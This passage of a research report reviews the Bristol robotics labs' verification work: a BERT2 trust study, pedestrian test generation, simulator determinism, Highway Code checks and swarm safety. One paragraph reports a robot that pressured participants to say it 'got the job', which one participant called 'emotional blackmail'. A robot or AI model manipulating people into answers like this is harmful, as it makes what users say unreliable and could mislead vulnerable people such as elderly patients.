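| Frustration | 2.52 | 2.80 | 2.23 |

People trusted B significantly less than A or C. They trusted C about as much as A, although C had dropped an egg and took 50% longer over the task. C also failed to understand speech in at least nine of the 21 sessions, and one man had to say "yes" four times before it released an egg. Even so, people felt less rushed with C than with A, and some thought C had been faster.

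Hamacher and colleagues conclude that most people prefer an expressive robot to a more efficient one. The evidence for this is moderate, because if people had no preference between A and C, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 6 would occur about 8% of the time. Every version's average trust score was below 3, the middle of the scale.

It is also unclear what people liked about C. The experiment had no version that talked and made no mistakes, so it cannot separate the effect of the apology from that of ordinary conversation. One participant who chose C said that its voice "stopped me wondering what was happening next", and that with the silent versions it was hard to know when to hold out a hand. For that person, C's questions may have mattered as much as its show of regret. At least six people reacted visibly to the apology and the sad face, and three seemed to copy the expression.

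The study had other limits. Dropping a polystyrene egg had no real consequences, and each person met the robot for less than an hour. The researchers discarded the results of two people who could not finish because BERT2 malfunctioned, which is a weakness in a study of how people respond to a robot's mistakes. Two observers who coded a sample of the video agreed poorly (0.250), so the researchers used the video to illustrate the questionnaire results instead of analysing it systematically.

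Later work suggests that an apology has a limited effect. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), researchers measured trust before and after a planned failure and an apology. Ratings of the robot's communication recovered strongly, but ratings of its competence recovered only partly. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes an experiment by Esterwood and Robert in which robots made repeated mistakes and no repair strategy fully restored trust. BERT2 dropped only one egg per session, so the experiment with BERT2 did not test how people respond to repeated mistakes.

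An apology may restore people's trust in a robot without improving its grip, so trust is poor evidence of safety. Eder presented the study as a complement to thorough V&V. What people tell a robot may also be unreliable. At the end of the task, C asked whether it had got the job and accepted only "yes" or "no". One man thought it looked sad when he refused, although nobody had programmed it to react, and another wrote "emotional blackmail" on his notepad. One woman tried "maybe", then said "yes", and afterwards chose A on the questionnaire. Hamacher and colleagues point out that such politeness could matter a good deal if a robot had to ask elderly people whether they had taken their medicine.

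## Who does what, and what has the partnership done since BERT2?

TSL mainly contributes methods for verification and test generation, while BRL contributes robots, test space and the staff to run them. UWE researchers at BRL also do their own safety research on hazards, ethics and transparency. Since BERT2, members of the two laboratories have applied their testing methods to driverless vehicles and a small swarm of robots.

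### The division of work

The laboratories state some of this division themselves in descriptions of particular projects, such as CAPRI, which developed driverless pods for short passenger journeys. According to the University of Bristol's *CAPRI (Connected & Autonomous POD on-Road Implementation)*, TSL would help create a "Digital MOT", named after Britain's annual roadworthiness test for cars. BRL would provide advanced testing equipment, and the company Test and Verification Solutions would provide tools. The UKRI Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Node in Functionality, a later project at the University of Bristol, lists researcher Simon Jones and technician Tom Didiot-Cook as supporting it at BRL.

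TSL is the obvious candidate to supply CAPRI's new verification techniques, but the university does not specify who would. TSL may also rely on BRL for knowledge of human-robot interaction. Neither laboratory says so, but BERT2's developers had that knowledge, and some of them wrote papers with Eder.

In practice the division of work is less clear, because BRL also counts verification as its own work. BRL's *Connected Autonomous Vehicles* describes the lab's "crucial role" in ROBOPILOT, a project to develop driverless electric delivery vans, as devising and running the V&V software for the van's decision-making system, with staff from both universities. The University of Bristol's *Advanced Verification for Safe and Trustworthy Robotic Assistants*, about a short project that began in December 2016, likewise places the robot safety research theme at both the university and BRL.

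It is just as hard to tell which lab did what in the BERT2 papers. Pipe, a UWE roboticist, co-wrote the main papers on verification. UWE also submitted the study by Webster and colleagues to the 2021 national research assessment, as BRL's primary output from Trustworthy Robotic Assistants. Universities submit papers that their own staff helped to write, so the submission is good evidence that UWE made a real contribution, but it does not show who did which part.

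### Safety research led from UWE

Chris Harper joined BRL full time in 2019 after many years as a safety consultant in fields such as aviation, rail and nuclear energy. According to UWE Bristol's *Dr Chris Harper*, from 2007 to 2014 he worked with the international committee that developed ISO 13482, a safety standard for service robots. The BERT2 researchers later took some of their requirements from this standard.

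Harper also helped develop Environmental Survey Hazard Analysis, a method for identifying what could go wrong with an autonomous system. Such analysis complements TSL's work, because generated tests can only check requirements that somebody has already written.

Alan Winfield, a co-founder of BRL and professor of robot ethics at UWE, studies what people need to know about a robot's decisions. He chaired the group that drafted IEEE 7001, a standard published in March 2022 that defines testable levels of transparency for five groups of people with different needs. Winfield spoke in the University of Bristol's Trustworthy Systems Lab Seminar Series in May 2021 on how to investigate accidents involving social robots, and later on IEEE 7001. These talks are evidence of contact between Winfield and TSL, but not of a joint project.

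BRL did some of its safety research with different partners. UWE Bristol's *Verifiable Autonomy* describes a project led by Liverpool, with Sheffield as another partner, in which BRL's task was to build robots that can behave ethically.

### Pedestrians who choose their moment

UWE wrote in its entry for the 2021 assessment that the ideas from the BERT2 study had passed to CAPRI, ROBOPILOT and CAV Forth, a project to run driverless buses in Scotland. The clearest example is Chance and colleagues' study of test generation, which CAPRI and ROBOPILOT partly funded. They again used belief-desire-intention agents to produce tests, but the agents were now pedestrians and the system under test was a car.

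The simulated car drove at 9 metres per second (about 20 mph) along a straight road 99 metres long. In a useful test, a pedestrian stepped into its path between 12 and 21 metres ahead. The car could not stop in less than 12 metres, so a collision with a closer pedestrian would be unavoidable and would reveal little about the car's software. The 21-metre limit allowed for one more second of driving at that speed.

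Chance and colleagues tried four kinds of pedestrian, with 1,000 runs for each, and varied the number of pedestrians from one to 20. The table gives results for runs with three pedestrians. The computing time covers the pedestrians' actions in an average successful test.

| Pedestrians' behaviour | Useful tests | Lines of code | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move at random | 42.7% | 23 | 0.09 s |
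| Walk along the pavement and cross at a random moment | 56.0% | 82 | 0.08 s |
| Walk along the pavement and cross when the car is near | 85.5% | 86 | 0.37 s |
| As above, but only the nearest pedestrian crosses | 71.7% | 235 | 0.49 s |

Directed pedestrians produce about one and a half times as many useful tests as random pedestrians who keep to the pavement until they cross. The researchers concluded that they produce twice as many, which is right when the comparison is with pedestrians who move entirely at random, but that comparison is less fair. The improvement is still large for four extra lines of code, which tell the pedestrian when to go. The most elaborate behaviour did worse because only one pedestrian had a chance to reach the right place.

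The random pedestrians needed less computing time. If failed attempts took as long as successful ones, each useful test took about 0.21 seconds of computing with random pedestrians (0.09 ÷ 0.427) and 0.43 seconds with directed pedestrians, who crossed when the car was near. The directed pedestrians would save time in a detailed simulator, where a wasted run takes far longer than computing the pedestrians' decisions.

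Chance and colleagues also wanted the pedestrians to behave naturally, so they gave each one 100 points for reaching the right zone and deducted one point for every time step and five for every time step in the road. The directed pedestrians scored better in groups because they stayed on the pavement until they had a reason to cross. This is a weak measure of realism, since someone who steps out whenever a car approaches is not behaving very naturally.

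The experiment also did not test the car, which never braked or turned. The results therefore measure how often the tests created a dangerous situation, not how many faults they would find.

### Does a simulator give the same answer twice?

A simulated test is much less useful if the result changes when an engineer repeats it. A fault may not reappear on the second run, or a car may pass a test it might fail on another run. In *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021) examined this problem in CARLA, a driving simulator built on a video game engine. Game designers want smooth, fast graphics and have little need for exact repetition.

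The researchers programmed cars and pedestrians to follow fixed paths at a T-junction. They repeated each of six scenarios 1,000 times, recorded every position ten times a second, and calculated how far the positions varied between runs:

Largest deviation = max σₐ(t), over all road users *a* and times *t*

Here σₐ(t) is the standard deviation of road user *a*'s position at time *t*. They set a limit of one centimetre, small enough to distinguish a collision from a near miss. They also ran other programs at the same time to raise the processor load to as much as 95%.

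| Scenario | Largest deviation, all runs | Load up to 75%, before any collision |
|---|---|---|
| Two cars, no collision | 3 cm | 0.7 cm |
| Two cars collide | 31 cm | 0.98 cm |
| Two cars and a pedestrian, no collision | 7 cm | 0.05 cm |
| Two cars and a pedestrian, one car hits the pedestrian | 59 cm | almost zero |
| Two pedestrians, with or without a collision | almost zero | almost zero |

Collisions and heavy loads caused most of the variation. About five seconds after one car hit the pedestrian, even the other car began to stray from its usual path. Chance and colleagues therefore recommend ending a test at the first collision and keeping the load at or below 75%.

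They suspected that the variation came from how the computer shares its processors among programs, which can change the order or timing of calculations. Giving the simulator higher priority reduced the variation at 75% load but did not remove it. Restricting the simulator to a single processor core gave only a 2% improvement. Rounding errors were not the cause, since a computer that repeats the same calculation in the same order makes the same error each time.

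Results can meet the one-centimetre limit even if a few runs have large errors. In early trials, 997 of 1,000 runs agreed almost perfectly, but three were off by more than about ten centimetres. If three runs in 1,000 are all ten centimetres off at the same moment, the standard deviation is only √(0.003 × 0.997) × 10 ≈ 0.55 cm, which is within the limit. An engineer who needs every run to be accurate should therefore also check the largest single error. The number of runs matters too, because 100 runs would have about a 74% chance of missing an error that occurs three times in 1,000.

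The figures apply to one computer and one version of CARLA, and the cars had no self-driving software, which could add more variation. The researchers' step-by-step procedure for measuring variation is more widely useful because other engineers can repeat it on their own machines.

### Turning the Highway Code into tests

*Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles using Assertion Checking* (Harper, Chance and colleagues, 2021) combines Harper's and Eder's approaches. Three of its authors were from UWE and three from TSL. They turned rules from the UK Highway Code, written for human drivers, into assertions that a computer can check.

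Rule 162 tells drivers to make sure that the road is "sufficiently clear ahead" before they overtake. To make this precise, the researchers worked out how much road a car needs to pull out, pass and cut back in without coming too close to anyone. Part of the calculation is the stopping distance in metres at a speed of *v* mph, which they fitted to the Highway Code's own table:

Stopping distance = 0.300*v* + (0.058 − 0.011*v* + 0.015*v*²)

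The first term is the distance the car covers while the driver reacts, and the part in brackets is the braking distance. At 25 mph the total is about 16.7 metres. A database stored each vehicle's position and compared the road available with the road needed when the car crossed the centre line.

The researchers tried this on three simulated runs in which a car overtook a parked vehicle at 25 mph while another car approached at the same speed. With 76 metres between the moving cars the manoeuvre was safe, with 58 metres they passed within a metre of each other, and with 36 metres they collided head-on. The check classed all three runs correctly when it was set to the car's actual driving style, which was moderate. Set to an aggressive style, which needs only 40 metres, it wrongly classed the near miss as safe. Set to a relaxed style, it classed even the safe run as unsafe. A tester who cannot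 see the car's plans therefore has to guess its driving style, which may change the result.

Harper and colleagues also applied related checks to a video of a human driver who began to overtake and then had to pull back. The result changed to "fail" about six seconds into the manoeuvre, when an oncoming car emerged from behind a dip and a bend. Light rain and the car's small size in the image changed the result back to "pass" for a few frames. The researchers had no speed readings, so they assumed everyone drove at the speed limit. The example shows why a car should keep checking after it starts to overtake, but it does not show that the system would work on a moving vehicle.

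Other rules cannot be checked from outside the car at all. Under Rule 163, drivers should use their mirrors and glance into the blind spot, but an observer cannot tell from a car's position whether its software has done anything equivalent. Harper and colleagues argue that the car would have to report what it perceived and how it decided. This is close to Winfield's work on transparency.

### Pods, vans and buses

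All three projects ran vehicles in public or at working sites. CAPRI's two pods carried visitors around London's Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park in September 2019, according to UWE Bristol's *Academics play role in public trial of driverless pods* (2019). ROBOPILOT's van moved around a working parcel depot with nobody on board, according to Butcher's *Arrival completes successful parcel depot autonomous trial* (2021).

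CAV Forth progressed furthest towards regular public use. On 15 May 2023, five self-driving buses began a passenger service on a 14-mile route across the Forth Road Bridge near Edinburgh, at up to 50 mph in ordinary traffic. UWE Bristol's *Autonomous bus service launches* (2023) notes that the law still required a safety driver.

BRL led the simulation, building a virtual copy of the route, including the traffic lights and road markings, and a digital model of the bus. CAVForth's *Simulation* explains that engineers connected a real driving system to the simulator, which replaced its usual sensor readings, so they could test situations too dangerous to stage on a road. In CAVForth's *Partners*, BRL describes a method that finds critical encounters largely automatically and runs thousands of variants of each. This method closely resembles the earlier work on test generation, although CAVForth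 credits BRL and does not mention TSL. CAVForth also does not report how many faults engineers found in simulation, so the launch of the service is weak evidence of how much the method contributed to safety.

### A swarm that blocked the fire exit

In November 2020 a University of Bristol team began a project on autonomous systems whose functions change over time, with £3 million in funding over three and a half years. The team was one of six linked groups in a national programme. Shane Windsor, an aerospace engineer, led it, and Eder was one of its six main researchers. They studied drones, soft robots and swarms, in which many simple robots work together without a central controller. The university wrote that the main aim was to find processes that build trust in such systems, more than to build the technologies.

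Judging by the people involved, TSL worked on verification. In *Researchers*, the UKRI Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Node in Functionality lists Greg Chance, a member of TSL, and Dhaminda Abeywickrama as verification specialists. They worked on swarms with Sabine Hauert of the University of Bristol, who leads swarm robotics at BRL. A swarm is hard to verify because its behaviour emerges from many encounters between robots, so checking one robot's program may not reveal it. In *AERoS*, Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2023) proposed a six-stage process for assuring the safety of this emergent behaviour, with requirements for the swarm as a whole.

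In *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (2024), Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues then applied corroborative V&V to five robots that fetched items in a mock cloakroom 3.7 metres square. The robots had to stay out of a zone in front of the fire exit. The researchers ran 1,000 simple simulations, ten detailed ones and five trials with real robots, each lasting 200 seconds. They also built models from the simulation data and checked them with PRISM, the model checker that the BERT2 researchers had used.

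The swarm broke the rule in both the simulations and the trials. The table gives the average time per run in the detailed simulations and the trials.

| Situation | Detailed simulation | Real robots |
|---|---|---|
| A robot in the forbidden zone | 46 s | 73 s |
| More than one robot in the buffer around it | 11 s | 44 s |
| A single robot in the buffer | 31 s | 80 s |

The agreement is unsurprising, because the robots wandered at random and had no information about where the fire exit was. The forbidden zone covered about 11.5% of the floor. If five robots were spread evenly and independently over the room, at least one would be in the zone for 1 − 0.885⁵, or about 46%, of the time, which is 91 seconds out of 200. The real figure was somewhat lower, perhaps because the robots started on the far side of the room. The model checking was not independent evidence either, since the researchers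 had built the models from the simulations.

The detailed simulator used the same control code as the real robots but underestimated crowding in the buffer by a factor of four. An engineer who relied on it would have underestimated how badly the robots might obstruct people leaving in a fire. Five trials are too few to explain the difference, and the cameras sometimes lost track of a robot when it was under a carrier.

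Model checking also showed that the robots in the simple simulation spent more time avoiding one another than doing their jobs, so they could get stuck in endless avoidance. The verification engineers had already persuaded the designers to add a separate step for putting down an item. Abeywickrama and colleagues proposed fixing the fire exit problem with a Bluetooth beacon that would signal the robots to keep away, but they had not yet tested it.

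The researchers do not say where they held the trials with real robots, but it was probably at BRL, since co-authors Jones and Didiot-Cook supported the project there.

### The partnership in late 2026

Joint papers by TSL and BRL from 2025 and 2026 are hard to find. The project on changing functionality was due to end in about May 2024, Abeywickrama has moved to the University of Manchester, and Pipe has retired from his chair. The University of Bristol still lists CAPRI and ROBOPILOT among TSL's projects, but their public trials took place in 2019 and 2021. CAV Forth's successor, CAVForth2, was to extend the bus route to Dunfermline. Bus-News lists UWE as a partner, but not BRL or the University of Bristol.

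The institutional link remains, as Bristol Robotics Laboratory (BRL) still lists Eder as its research lead for verification and validation and as a contributor to its work on driverless vehicles, though some of its staff profiles are out of date. Lars Kunze, who directs BRL with Arthur Richards, is UWE's professor of safety for robotics and autonomous systems. He previously led a research group at the Oxford Robotics Institute, and he works on robots that can explain their behaviour to people. His interests overlap with Eder's and Winfield's, but his BRL profile lists no joint work with TSL.
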